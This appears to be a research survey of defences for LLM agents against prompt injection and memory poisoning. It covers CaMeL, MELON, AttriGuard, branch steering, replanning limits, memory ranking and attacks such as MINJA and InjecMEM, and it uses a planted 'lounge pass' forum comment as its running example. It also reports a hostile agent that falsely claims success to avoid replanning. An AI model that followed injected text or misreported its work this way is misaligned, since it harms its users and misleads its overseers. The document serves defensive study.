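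In one 2026 measurement, CaMeL stopped every attack but solved only about half as many ordinary tasks as the undefended agent. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured a smaller loss in task performance, about 20%, with token use about five times the baseline. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL's task performance as comparable to an undefended agent's. Both 2026 measurements come from researchers proposing a rival defence, though both also found that CaMeL let no attacks through.

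MELON lost fewer ordinary tasks, but it ends the whole task when it raises an alarm, so an attacker who only wants to stop the rebooking can trigger an alarm. Repeating the user's request after the tool results recovered most of the tasks lost under attack, probably because it kept the agent from following the planted text.

These fixed attacks are less informative on newer models. In *Trident*'s tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted all 909 attacks without any defence. Adding CaMeL could not improve on that, and it cut the share of ordinary tasks solved from 86.6% to 46.4%. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) generated new attack cases for a recent model that had resisted the selected old ones. The new attacks succeeded 17.5% of the time with no defence, 2.5% with CaMeL and 20% with MELON. All the reported rates are multiples of 2.5%, so there may have been only 40 cases, and the gap between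 MELON and no defence may be a single case. The model solved 27.5% of the tasks with CaMeL and 90% with PromptArmor, a detector that let through 7.5% of the attacks.

### Adaptive attacks and later versions

MELON no longer had low attack success rates when Nasr and colleagues tested it with adaptive attacks. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that MELON and other defences that did well on fixed tests let through up to 50% of adaptive attacks. They used a small model and 40 cases chosen for their vulnerability.

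AttriGuard, built by He, Zhu and colleagues, reverses MELON's test. It keeps the user's request and weakens any wording in the outside text that could act as a command, while trying to preserve the facts. It then reruns the agent and checks whether it still proposes the same call. The agent should still propose booking the 11:15, because the traveller asked for a flight, but not buying a lounge pass, because that request came only from the comment. The second run repeats the original run's earlier steps exactly so that small differences don't accumulate.

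AttriGuard blocked every fixed attack in testing, but it reduced ordinary performance by about 3% and doubled token use. Adaptive attacks against it succeeded 6.6% of the time on Gemini 2.5, compared with 29.5% to 82% against the other defences in the same test. These results are encouraging, but the attackers were from the team that built the defence. The agent still reads hostile text while planning, and the researchers acknowledge they have no proof of robustness.

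Other successors vary what the second run sees. *AgentSentry* (2026) uses up to four replays, with and without the user's request and with raw or cleaned tool results. *CausalArmor* (2026) removes pieces of the input to measure how much each influenced the action, and applies its defence only when an untrusted piece had more influence than the user's request. *PlanGuard* (2026) combines the two main designs by using an isolated planner to check the actions of an agent that reads everything. It argues that adaptive attacks should be difficult, but this argument is weaker evidence than an attempt to break the system.

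### When the plan has to change

If hostile text can't alter an agent's plan, legitimate new information can't either. Xiang and colleagues describe an agent that fetches sales figures from a billing service. The service has moved to a new address, and the old one returns an error. An agent with a fixed plan keeps calling the old address instead of looking up the new one. By their count, only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require a change of plan or permissions, so scores on that benchmark probably understate how much fixing the plan reduces an agent's usefulness.

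*Trident* supports this with ReplanInject, a benchmark of 45 tasks. In 43 of them, part of the plan depends on material the agent has to read. With GPT-4.1 and no attack, CaMeL completed 7.4% of the tasks, compared with about 86% for an undefended agent. In 574 of CaMeL's 1,215 runs, counting those with and without attacks, a rule blocked a call only because it depended on outside data, even though it contained nothing from an attacker. *AgentDyn* (2026) likewise found that nearly all defences with near-perfect scores on older benchmarks struggled on tasks that changed partway through.

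The planner can prepare for some changes by writing alternatives into the plan. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to agents that operate a screen. Its planner, CaMeL-NOVA, writes instructions such as "if a cookie notice appears, close it", and a quarantined model reports what is on the screen. The average plan had about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 calls and 4 branches for an AgentDojo plan. Of 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved without the defence, this design solved 57% in at least one of five attempts, but only 28% on a single attempt. It used 1.9 times as many tokens as the undefended agent.

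Planning for alternatives also lets an attacker choose among them. Suppose the rebooking plan includes a more expensive flight in case the 11:15 is full. A false "sold out" notice then makes the agent buy the expensive one without adding any step to the plan. Foerster and colleagues call this *branch steering*. The design in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* has the same limit, since outside data can determine which planned branch the agent follows but cannot create new ones.

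Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*, found that such attacks succeeded against CaMeL-NOVA in 87.8% of 74 cases, compared with 90.5% against an ordinary agent. CaMeL-NOVA leaves out CaMeL's rules about data, partly because a click has no fixed meaning that a rule could check. The researchers' system, COBRA, decides in advance which sites, operations and values each branch may use, then checks the web requests that the clicks produce. It blocked every attack in the test and kept 97% of ordinary performance. COBRA can limit what the agent does if the notice is false, though it can't establish whether the 11:15 is really full.

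Re-execution is hard to use in this setting. Zingrillo and colleagues point out that clicks and keystrokes reveal little about the task behind them, and that a second run usually can't start from an exact copy of a live desktop.

### Replanning with limited information

Branches cover only the changes that the planner foresaw. *ActGuard* (2026) gives the agent more freedom by predicting only which tools it is likely to use next. If the agent calls a tool outside the prediction, *ActGuard* examines the call instead of automatically blocking it, so the agent can change its approach as it learns more.

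The *Trident* system lets a shielded planner revise its plan, but limits how much it can learn from untrusted text. The planner can ask a quarantined model questions with a fixed set of answers. Whether the 11:15 is still available is a yes-or-no question, which costs one bit. Choosing one of three flights, or none of them, costs log₂ 4 = 2 bits. The planner can pass longer text to a tool but cannot read it. A report that a call succeeded or failed also costs a bit if hidden data could have affected the outcome. With a budget of β bits for answers and σ for these reports, an attacker can select among at most

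2^(β + σ)

different courses of action, if the models' random choices and the user's decisions stay the same. With three bits in total, that is eight.

A third model writes the agent's permissions from the user's request and other trusted inputs before the agent reads anything untrusted. If the agent needs to exceed those permissions, the program asks the user, but the user cannot override an administrator's limits.

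The bit count offers little protection by itself. A typical ReplanInject run used at least 19 bits for answers and 5 for reports, which allows about 17 million courses of action. Even a single bit can cause harm if the permissions allow a harmful choice. In the main experiments, the budgets were also too large to run out, so the protection came from hiding the text, restricting permissions and asking the user.

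Across four models, the system completed 54% to 74% of attacked ReplanInject tasks. Attacks succeeded 3% to 5% of the time when the user approved every request, and never when the user rejected every request that showed the attacker's action. Rates for real users would fall in between. The strongest adaptive attack raised the success rate to 10% when the user approved every request. The program asked for approval about once per task. On AgentDojo with GPT-4.1, a run cost about ten times as much as an undefended one.

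*Kaer* (Mallick, Rose and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar limit to groups of agents that work under a coordinating planner. An agent that fails must pick the reason from a fixed list, which includes "access denied" and "information not found". The planner sees only that reason and can change the plan only through seven operations, including retrying a step, reassigning it and adding a new one. Software then checks the new plan against the permissions.

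The researchers used 14 tasks that required replanning and made one agent hostile in the attack trials. These are the results with GPT-5.6 Sol:

| System | Attacks blocked | Ordinary tasks completed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Magentic-One, no defence | 35.0% | 91.4% |
| Kaer, with failure reports in free text | 75.7% | 74.3% |
| Kaer, with fixed failure reasons | 92.3% | 64.3% |

Replacing free text with fixed reasons prevented about two thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, but lowered the task completion rate by ten percentage points. Kaer replans only after a reported failure, so a hostile agent can still avoid triggering a new plan by doing nothing and reporting success. In trials where the hostile agent always claimed success, adding a model to check its output raised the share of blocked attacks from about 87% to 97%.

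Most of the tasks Kaer failed needed a fact that the list of reasons couldn't express. In the rebooking task, the planner would learn from "information not found" that the disruption page no longer offers the fee waiver, but not that the airline has moved it to its phone app. An agent allowed to report the new location in its own words could repair the plan, but a hostile agent could use the same freedom to send the planner somewhere else.

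## How adaptive memory works, and whether it helps under noise and change

Memory helps only if the agent stores true notes, finds the right one when it matters, and drops notes that no longer hold. If an airline moves its fee waiver from the disruption page to its phone app, an agent that remembers the old page may do worse than one that remembers nothing. It might try the page, find no waiver and tell the traveller the airline has stopped offering one, while an agent without the note would search from scratch. Most published gains from memory come from tasks in which nothing changed, so they show little about whether agents drop outdated notes.

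### What the agent writes, finds, revises and deletes

After a task, the agent can store the full record of what it did, or a model can condense the record into a short lesson. For the rebooking, the full record would include every search result, while the lesson might be just the note about the disruption page.

When a new task arrives, a program ranks the stored notes and pastes the best few into the agent's context. A simple ranking score multiplies relevance, age and past usefulness:

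score = relevance × 0.5^(age/h) × (s + 1)/(u + 2)

Relevance is the cosine similarity between the vectors that represent the note and the task. The half-life h is the time a note takes to lose half its weight. The agent has used the note u times, and s of those tasks succeeded. Adding 1 to s and 2 to u gives an unused note a neutral usefulness of 0.5.

Suppose the agent has found the waiver in the app and saved a new note without removing the old one. With a half-life of 90 days, the scores might look like this:

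| Note | Relevance | Age | Past uses | Age factor | Usefulness | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The waiver is on the disruption page | 0.90 | 60 days | 9, all successful | 0.63 | 0.91 | 0.52 |
| The waiver has moved to the app | 0.80 | 1 day | None | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

The outdated note ranks above the new one because of its successes before the move. Each failure now lowers its usefulness, but the new note overtakes it only after four failures. If the agent tries the old page, recovers by itself and completes the booking, the program may credit the old note with another success.

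A half-life of 30 days would put the new note first immediately, but it would also lower the ranking of old notes that are still true, such as how the traveller's name is spelled in her passport. The agent can avoid this trade-off by revising the old note when it discovers the change, because then no outdated note is left to rank against the new one.

Usefulness scores also depend on crediting the right note. In *TAME* (2026), a model rates how much each retrieved memory contributed to the outcome, and memories that contributed more gain or lose more value. The value of a note that the agent read but ignored barely changes. *Seeing, Maintaining, and Learning* (2026), a survey of agent memory, points out that it is often clear quickly whether a retrieved note helped, but the effects of writing, merging or forgetting a note may appear much later. For example, an agent might delete the note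 about the app in March and not need it until an airline cancels a flight in June.

Deletion keeps the memory small and removes bad notes. One of the simplest deletion rules is first in, first out. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) uses a memory that holds at most three lessons and deletes the oldest, however useful, to make room for a new one.

### Lessons, strategies and playbooks

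An early design, *Reflexion* (2023), has the model write down why an attempt failed and adds that text to the context for the next attempt. This raised success on AlfWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, by 22 percentage points over 12 rounds, and improved results on HotpotQA by 20% and on Python exercises by up to 11%. The agent in these tests could retry the same task, but an agent helping a traveller get to a 4 pm meeting may have only one chance.

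*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) carries lessons over to different tasks. A model judges whether the agent succeeded and extracts up to three items from the record, each with a title, a one-sentence description and some advice. It draws strategies from successes and warnings from failures. For a new task, the program finds the most similar earlier task and adds that task's items to the agent's instructions. To isolate the effect of what they stored, the researchers only added items and never merged or deleted them.

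*Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes ACE, a system that keeps a single playbook for the agent to read on every task. ACE uses one model in three roles: it attempts the task, draws lessons from the attempt, and proposes small edits to the playbook. Each entry has counters for how often the model marked it helpful or harmful. Ordinary code merges the edits and removes near-duplicates.

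The edits are small because a model that rewrites all its notes can lose most of them. In a run of an earlier method, Dynamic Cheatsheet, one rewrite shrank the notes from 18,282 tokens to 122, and accuracy fell from 66.7% to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent achieved with no notes.

The table compares each memory design with the same model without memory and with the best rival memory in the same test. WebArena has tasks on working copies of websites, such as a shop and a forum. The finance tests involve labelling terms in company filings and calculating with financial formulas.

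| Memory | Tasks | Model | No memory | Best rival memory | This memory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReasoningBank | WebArena | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.5% | 44.1% | 48.8% |
| ReasoningBank | WebArena | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.7% | 47.7% | 53.9% |
| ReasoningBank | WebArena | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.7% | 42.6% | 46.3% |
| ReasoningBank | SWE-bench Verified | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.0% | 53.4% | 57.4% |
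| ACE | AppWorld | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 42.4% | 51.9% | 59.5% |
| ACE | Finance, correct answers withheld | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 69.1% | 65.4% | 72.9% |

ACE's AppWorld result includes practice on separate training tasks. Without that practice it scored 56.1%, still well above the rival.

On WebArena with Gemini 2.5 Flash, ReasoningBank used about 4% more tokens than an agent without memory but took fewer steps, 8.3 compared with 9.7. On the shopping tasks, success rose from 39.0% with no memory to 49.7% with one earlier experience, but was only 44.4% with four. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that extra experiences bring conflicting or irrelevant advice.

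Later systems also revise how they manage memory. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) reports training 13.6 times faster than ACE, and playbooks that lose 4% to 7% less performance when passed from a stronger model to a weaker one. But *Where Self-Evolving Memory Systems Lose Their Gains* (2026) found that changing a memory system's settings and prompts broke some answers while fixing others. In one run with GPT-4o, the regression rate was 7.3% for larger changes to the retrieval settings and 4.4% for other edits.

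All of these gains were measured on tasks without injected noise, so they are gains in ordinary accuracy. With ReasoningBank, Gemini 2.5 Flash solves about a fifth more WebArena tasks. If noise reduced its successes by the same proportion with ReasoningBank as without it, it would still solve about a fifth more tasks under noise, but its robustness ratio would be the same.

### Copying good work and bad

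Stored experience strongly influences an agent's output. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied one agent that answers questions about health records by writing code, one that plans a car's path, and one that identifies attacks on a network. They found that the more closely a new task resembled a stored one, the more closely the agent's output resembled the stored output. They call this *experience-following*. It helps when the stored output is right, but a wrong stored output spreads its mistake to new tasks.

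The researchers isolated the effect of wrong entries by letting the driving agent retrieve the same records, but with the stored paths replaced by correct ones. The agent immediately performed better. When it stored everything it did, the gap between its performance with and without the corrections grew over time, because each copied error became an example for later tasks.

A simple calculation shows how copying can make a useful memory harmful. Suppose an agent without memory errs on 20% of tasks. With memory, it retrieves one random entry per task, errs 10% of the time if the entry is right and 70% if it is wrong, and stores every result. If x is the share of wrong entries, the agent's error rate is 0.1(1 − x) + 0.7x. The memory settles where this rate equals x:

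x = 0.1/(1 − 0.7 + 0.1) = 25%

Although correct entries halve the error rate, the agent ends up making more errors than it did without memory. If a judge must approve each result before the agent stores it, and the judge is right 73% of the time with its errors falling at random, the agent's error rate settles at about 13%. Even a mediocre filter therefore helps if its mistakes are unrelated to the agent's.

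Xiong and colleagues compared several ways to choose what to store, using GPT-4o mini on about 1,200 to 2,400 tasks per agent. The baseline was a fixed set of starting examples. The table also shows the effect of deleting entries that the agent had retrieved at least five times with poor average results.

| What the agent stores | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
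| Nothing beyond the starting examples | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every result | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Results that a model approves | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| The same, with deletion | 32.0% | 34.0% | 53.1% |
| Results that pass a check against the correct answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |
| The same, with deletion | 42.7% | 51.8% | 67.7% |

Storing everything was worse than storing nothing new for two of the agents and made no real difference for the third. Checking results against the correct answer helped all three, and deleting entries then helped further. But when a model did the checking, deleting entries lowered the network agent's score by more than seven points, because the model also made mistakes about which entries to remove.

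The best results therefore depend on correct answers, which a deployed agent rarely has. Sometimes it can use the outcome instead. A rebooking agent can check whether the airline issued the ticket, but not so easily whether the flight it chose was the best one.

Deletion also saved space. The researchers combined the results-based rule with one that removes entries the agent has rarely or never used recently. When checking was reliable, the health-record agent then scored 42.9% with 248 entries, compared with 38.9% and 1,012 entries without deletion.

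### When the feedback is wrong

Agents without an answer key have to learn from imperfect judgements. Ouyang and colleagues found that ReasoningBank's judge was right about only 72.7% of the shopping tasks. To see how much this mattered, they replaced it with a simulated judge that made random errors at a set rate. The agent's success rate was similar with judges that were right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, and highest with a perfect judge.

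*Remember the Decision, Not the Description* (2026) reports a similar test of DeMem, a memory for answering questions about long conversations. The researchers reversed 0%, 10% or 20% of the scores that DeMem learned from and left the final grading unchanged. Performance declined gradually, and with 10% of the scores reversed, DeMem still beat the strongest rival memory. Zhang and colleagues instead corrupted ACE's lessons, and ACE still outperformed the model without a playbook unless every update was deliberately harmful.

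These experiments directly test robustness to noisy feedback, and the results are encouraging. But the simulated judge and the reversed scores were wrong at random, whereas a real judge often makes the same mistakes as the agent. *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (2026) argues that a judge's average accuracy matters less than whether its errors are independent of the agent's bias in grading itself. ReasoningBank uses the same model as judge and agent, so their errors are unlikely to be independent. In the calculation above, a judge that approved all of the agent's mistakes would return the error rate to 25%.

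In ACE's finance tests, building a playbook without seeing the correct answers lowered the score on one task and raised it on another. On the labelling test, the model scored 70.7% without a playbook. When it built one during the test, it scored 76.7% if it could see the correct answers afterwards and 67.3% if it could not. On the formula test, its score rose from 67.5% to 78.5% without the answers. Zhang and colleagues attribute losses like the one in labelling to misleading signals getting into the playbook. On AppWorld, an agent without the correct answers still gets some feedback, because it learns whether its code ran.

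Missing feedback doesn't always hurt. *Review the Episodes, Refine the Lessons* (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on physical tasks, with 20 episodes per task and a memory that started empty. Telling the agent whether it had succeeded raised its success rate at installing a gear from 25% to 65%, but lowered it from 60% to 30% at tightening a nut and from 90% to 65% at putting a peg in a hole. With so few episodes, some of these differences may be due to chance. Over the last five episodes of eight such series, the average score was 98.0 with feedback, 90.0 without it and 71.2 without the evolving memory, so the agent evidently learned a good deal from watching its own attempts, even when it wasn't told whether they had succeeded.

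Users can also give feedback that is consistently wrong. *MemEvoBench* (2026) simulates users who reward risky shortcuts and complain about safe answers that have drawbacks for them. The agent stores each response and faces related situations over three rounds. A traveller who praises the agent for skipping the baggage rules gives the same kind of feedback. Because the feedback is always wrong in the same direction, collecting more of it does not correct the error.

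### Recovery planning with a selective memory

In three linked papers, Adam, an independent researcher, combines memory with replanning and tests both under faults. *HB-Eval* (Adam, 2025) reports a 42.9-point gap between normal and stressed performance for ReAct, a standard agent loop without lasting memory. An agent with Adam's memory and planner reached a recovery score of 94.2%. If these figures were reliable, they would be among the strongest evidence for adaptive memory as a defence.

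The 500 episodes cover logistics, healthcare and coding. A program inserts one of six kinds of fault into each episode, such as a tool error, contradictory data or a plausible but false reply. The recovery score is 1 if the agent reaches its goal within two steps of the fault, 0.5 if it does so later and 0 if it never does.

The 42.9-point gap is ReAct's success rate of 85.2% minus its recovery score of 42.3%, so it compares two different measures. The described procedure inserts a fault into every trial and includes no separate run under normal conditions. If both numbers come from the same trials, ReAct succeeded 85.2% of the time despite the faults. An agent with that success rate that always needed more than two steps to recover would have a recovery score of 42.6%, close to ReAct's 42.3%. The gap may therefore reflect slow recoveries rather than extra failures.

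A bigger problem with the 94.2% recovery score is that the new agent's success rate was 88.7%. By definition, an agent's recovery score cannot exceed its success rate on the same trials. Timing makes such a high score even harder to explain, because an agent that meets a fault at step 3 of an eight-step task cannot finish within two steps, however well it recovers, and so can score at most 0.5.

*Adapt-Plan* (Adam, 2026) gives success rates for phases with and without injected faults, which allows a fairer comparison. The episodes ran in a text simulation with tool failures, delays and contradictory data.

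| Agent | Success without faults | Success with faults | Robustness ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReAct | 88% | 70% | 0.80 |
| Reflexion | 92% | 85% | 0.92 |
| Adapt-Plan | 95% | 94% | 0.99 |

Measured this way, ReAct lost 18 points rather than 43, and Adapt-Plan lost almost nothing. This is some evidence of greater robustness, but each figure comes from only 25 episodes, and the two phases may have used different tasks.

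In *HB-Eval*, adding an unfiltered memory to ReAct raised its recovery score from 42.3% to 58.7%, and storing only good episodes raised it to 73.2%. The corresponding scores in *Adapt-Plan* were 40%, 52% and 64%. Xiong and colleagues also found that filtering helps. *Adapt-Plan* reports 71% for memory combined with its replanning rule, but neither paper tests replanning without memory, so it is unclear whether the rule would have done as well alone.

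The replanning rule calls for a change when the number of steps the agent expected to need, divided by the number it has taken, falls below 0.7. For a seven-step plan, that first happens at step 11, although the faults arrive at steps 3 to 5. The rule as written would therefore react late, though Adam presents it as a way to catch problems early.

*Eval-Driven Memory (EDM)* (Adam, 2026) tests a memory that stores an episode only if its efficiency is at least 0.8 and its reasoning is easy to trace. The test runs the same 50 simulated episodes five times. Average efficiency fell from 0.82 to 0.57 with a memory that kept everything, and stayed near 0.9 with the selective one. The paper reports that 88% of the selective memory's episodes were high quality, compared with 45% without selection. But "high quality" means an efficiency of at least 0.8, which is also the threshold for storage, so the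 figure should be 100%. The paper doesn't explain how 15 of the 125 stored episodes fell below the threshold.

Adam acknowledges that the agent was designed with knowledge of the measures used to test it, and calls for independent validation. The papers also leave out most attacks. *HB-Eval* lists prompt injection as something it omits, and *Adapt-Plan* states that it does not fully analyse robustness under adversarial conditions and leaves memory poisoning to later work.

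One failure in *HB-Eval* shows that memory can mislead an agent even without an attacker. The agent had to recommend a treatment for a rare genetic disorder from conflicting drug data. It retrieved a strategy from work on common diseases, which was to trust the most recent publication, and recommended a treatment based on a study of 12 patients. The retrieval system assigned the match high confidence because both tasks involved conflicting medical data.

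### When the rules change

Xiong and colleagues come closest to testing memory under change. They sorted the health-record and driving tasks into three groups of similar tasks and presented one group after another, so the kind of task changed between groups. The agent generally performed about as well as it did when the tasks were in mixed order. This tested how well the agent adapts to new tasks, but not whether it removes outdated entries, because the correct answer to each task stayed the same.

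The other experiments don't test outdated memory either. ReasoningBank and ACE learned from ordinary benchmark tasks, and Adam ran repeatedly on the same episodes. Adam's retrieval rule multiplies a stored plan's similarity to the current one by its past efficiency. It has no term for the plan's age, so if the airline moves the fee waiver, a plan that uses the disruption page and was efficient in the past keeps its high rank.

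A direct test would let an agent learn under one set of rules, change a rule without warning, and count how many tasks the agent takes to recover. An agent with an empty memory should face the same tasks, so that the difference between the two agents' results measures the harm from outdated notes. Adding noise to the tools would make the test harder and more realistic, since a single failed lookup could mean either that the page has moved or that the site is briefly down.

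Deleting notes based on past results can be slow to remove outdated ones. For health records, Xiong and colleagues' stricter version deletes an entry when its average success over all its uses falls to 70% or less. Under that rule, a note that worked 20 times before an airline changed its rules would be deleted only after the ninth failure in a row. If the average covered only the last five uses, the note would be deleted after two failures, but so would a good note that failed during two brief outages. An agent can avoid both problems by checking the airline's current rules after the first failure. This takes an extra tool call, and it works only if the agent suspects the note and not the tool.

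## Attacks on stored memory, and memories that check themselves

In memory poisoning, an attacker gets false or hostile content into an agent's long-term memory, where it causes harm in a later task. Suppose the rebooking agent reads the forum comment about lounge passes but buys nothing because the traveller has spent her budget. At the end of the task, it saves the note "This airline requires a lounge pass before a changed ticket becomes valid." Two months later, the airline cancels another flight. The agent retrieves the note and buys a pass without opening the forum, where moderators may have deleted the comment weeks ago.

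A scanner that checks web pages for hostile text finds nothing in the second task, because the agent opens no hostile page. The planted note is in the agent's own words and is stored among legitimate notes in the same format. Chu points out that planting the note looks like a normal write and exploiting it looks like a normal read, so no single session contains evidence of both. An auditor has to compare sessions to find the attack.

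### How a planted claim reaches a later task

*MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for this kind of attack, describes an agent's memory with two operations:

M_t = U(M_{t−1}, τ_t) and c_t = ρ(M_{t−1}, x_t)

Before session t, the retrieval step ρ uses the new request x_t to pick the notes c_t that the agent will read. After the session, the update U combines the old memory M_{t−1} with τ_t, the record of the session. The attacker changes only one tool result, but that result becomes part of τ_t and can then enter the memory and every later session that retrieves it.

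The attack has to get through four stages, and a defence can act at each.

| Stage | What the attacker needs | What can stop it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Writing | The agent saves the claim | Screening new notes, or refusing notes based on untrusted sources |
| Revision | The claim keeps its meaning when the agent shortens or merges notes | Checking notes against their sources during revision |
| Retrieval | The note ranks among the few that the agent reads | Competition from honest notes, or filtering by source and trust |
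| Action | The planner follows the note | Comparing it with other notes, checking the facts again, or asking the user |

An attack's chance of success is the product of its chances of passing each stage, with each chance measured among the attacks that passed the earlier stages. Halving any one of these chances therefore halves the total.

Revision can leave an attack intact. *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that the stored note need not copy the attacker's words. It only has to preserve the meaning that the attack depends on. Shortening "passengers on this route must obtain a lounge pass before their changed ticket is valid" to "lounge pass required" still leaves the false requirement in memory. Revision works better against attacks that depend on an exact string of characters.

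### Summaries of a full context

Some agents also write notes to themselves during a task. When the context fills up, the agent's software replaces the history with a summary, a step called *compaction*, and the model continues from there. Convective's *AI Agent Memory Poisoning*, a consultancy's December 2026 article, warns that nobody reads these summaries and that the model treats them as a true record of what happened.

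Compaction can remove the evidence that a claim came from a stranger. Before compaction, the context contains the forum page, marked as a tool result. Afterwards, it may contain only "Flight 11:15 fits. Lounge pass needed first." *MemLineage* (2026) explains why a filter that reads only the content can't catch this. The model summarised its context faithfully, so the result looks like any other faithful summary.

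Convective recommends allowing facts but never rules in summaries, and reloading the original instructions after every compaction. Reloading would restore the traveller's €150 limit if the summary had dropped or changed it. But an attacker can phrase a rule as a fact, such as "the ticket is invalid without a pass", which would still be allowed into the summary.

### What attackers have achieved

The early demonstrations assumed an attacker who could write to the memory directly, which few outsiders can do in a working product. *AgentPoison* (2024) attacked a driving agent, a question-answering agent and a health-records agent in this way. The attacks poisoned fewer than one in a thousand entries, succeeded more than 80% of the time on average, and lowered ordinary performance by less than 1%.

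Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, removed this requirement. Their attack, MINJA, needs only an ordinary user's account. It relies on the agent keeping one memory for all its users, so that the agent can retrieve records of the attacker's requests when someone else asks a question. In the health tests, the attacker tried to make the agent look up the wrong patient or substitute one drug for another. On average, 98.2% of the attacker's requests produced the intended false record. An average of 76.8% of the victims' later requests went wrong, with a range from 57% for patient records to 99% for one shopping agent.

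In *InjecMEM*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (August 2026) describe an attack of the same name that needs only one interaction. The attacker has no access to the memory store but has full access to the internals of the agent's language model, which is realistic for models with public weights. On the memory system MemoryOS, the agent retrieved the planted record for 46.5% of later questions on the target topic. When it did, it gave the attacker's answer 76.6% of the time, for an overall success rate of 35.6%. On a second system, MemGPT, the overall rate was 18.1%.

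The agent retrieved the planted record less often as its memory grew. It retrieved the record for 61.4% of first questions on the topic after the attack, but for only 35.4% over the first 50. The attack also worked poorly on model families it had not been prepared for. Tian and colleagues designed it mainly for systems that store conversations word for word, and they leave open whether it could survive heavy rewriting of the stored text.

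*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) tested a wider range of attacks with a benchmark, MPBench. Its six types of attack succeeded about 50% of the time on average against two agents, and more often when an agent read and wrote memory more freely. Defences designed for ordinary prompt injection gave only partial protection.

### When the memory already holds honest entries

Many demonstrations started with an almost empty memory, which favours the attacker because few legitimate entries compete with the planted ones. Three studies of MINJA varied how full the memory was at the start: the original study, *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (Devarangadi Sunil, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), and *MAFIA* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026).

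| Study | Task | Honest entries or requests | Attack requests per target | Attack success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dong and colleagues | Patient records | 25 | 15 | 68.9% |
| Dong and colleagues | Patient records | 100 | 15 | 31.1% |
| Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues | Patient records | 0 | 2 | 62% |
| Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues | Patient records | 6 | 2 | 6.7% |
| Chen, Gao and colleagues | Patient records | About 5,800 | 90 | 60.1% |
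| Chen, Gao and colleagues | Drugs | About 5,800 | 30 | 66.3% |
| Chen, Gao and colleagues | Shopping | 2,000 | 30 | 8.9% |
| Chen, Gao and colleagues | Software | 2,000 | 30 | 29.6% |

In the larger test, the attack succeeded two times in three, even though the 30 attack requests for each drug made up about 0.5% of the memory. This result doesn't support Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues' conclusion that a hospital with millions of records would be very hard to attack.

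The total size of a memory matters less than how many honest entries closely resemble the victim's request, because those entries compete with the planted ones for the few places in the agent's context. In the test with six honest entries, two concerned the victim. The agent also ranked entries by edit distance, the number of characters that differ, which put the longer attack records at a disadvantage. The study used a single victim, so its 6.7% is weak evidence about other cases. Dong and colleagues found that more honest requests made a large difference for patient records but little for drugs or shopping. They suggest that questions about patients are short and alike, so honest ones crowd out the planted ones.

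Retrieving more entries weakened this protection. When the agent in the small test read ten entries at a time instead of three, attack success rose from 6% to 38%.

The effect of memory size is hard to isolate in the shopping results. MINJA succeeded 99% of the time against a GPT-4o shopping agent whose memory started empty, and 9% of the time against one with 2,000 entries. But the second agent ran on a newer model, GPT-5.4 mini, and only a third of the attack requests produced the intended record.

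### Attacks outside the laboratory

Nobody seems to have published a first-hand account of criminals poisoning a working agent's memory in 2026. The public cases are tests and demonstrations. According to Constantin, research teams published four attacks on agents within ten days in July, one of which used poisoned memory. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* describes a threat model from the security company Forcepoint, in which hidden text on a web page becomes a "fact" that an agent trusts in unrelated tasks weeks later.

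The developer calasdansketch reports in *I ran 22 memory-poisoning attacks against my AI agents' shared memory* (November 2026) that two of the 22 attacks got through. The article also promotes a product. Even if the 22 were a random sample of possible attacks, the result would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 1% to 29%.

### Recording where each note came from

The most direct defence is to store each note with its source. Each new note inherits the sources of the material it is based on, much as CaMeL labels the values in a plan. *MemLineage* uses a cryptographic signature to attach a trust label to each entry, which makes tampering detectable, and records which earlier entries each new one came from.

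*When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) argues that trust should depend on the source as well as the content, because an attacker can make any claim sound confident. It proposes

trust = min(trust in the source, trust in the content)

Suppose the agent trusts the forum at 0.2, and the lounge-pass claim is so convincing that its content scores 0.9. Averaging the two scores would give 0.55, which might be enough for the agent to act on the claim. Taking the minimum gives 0.2, however well the attacker writes. A summary based on the claim inherits the low score, so compaction no longer hides that some of it came from a stranger.

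Recording a claim's source doesn't settle whether the claim is true. The forum may be right, and the airline's own page may be out of date. Recording sources also helps less against MINJA, in which the attacker and the victim are both ordinary users of the same agent. The memory would have to record which user each entry came from and limit that entry's effect on other users. Chen, Gao and colleagues recommend tracking sources and restricting who can write to memory, but they did not test either.

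### Trust scores that decay

Another defence, built by Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues, gave each note a trust score when the agent saved it, lowered the score as the note aged and ignored notes below a threshold. A guard model rated each new note for safety and relevance. Further checks searched for known attack patterns and compared answers with known correct answers, which a deployed agent would rarely have.

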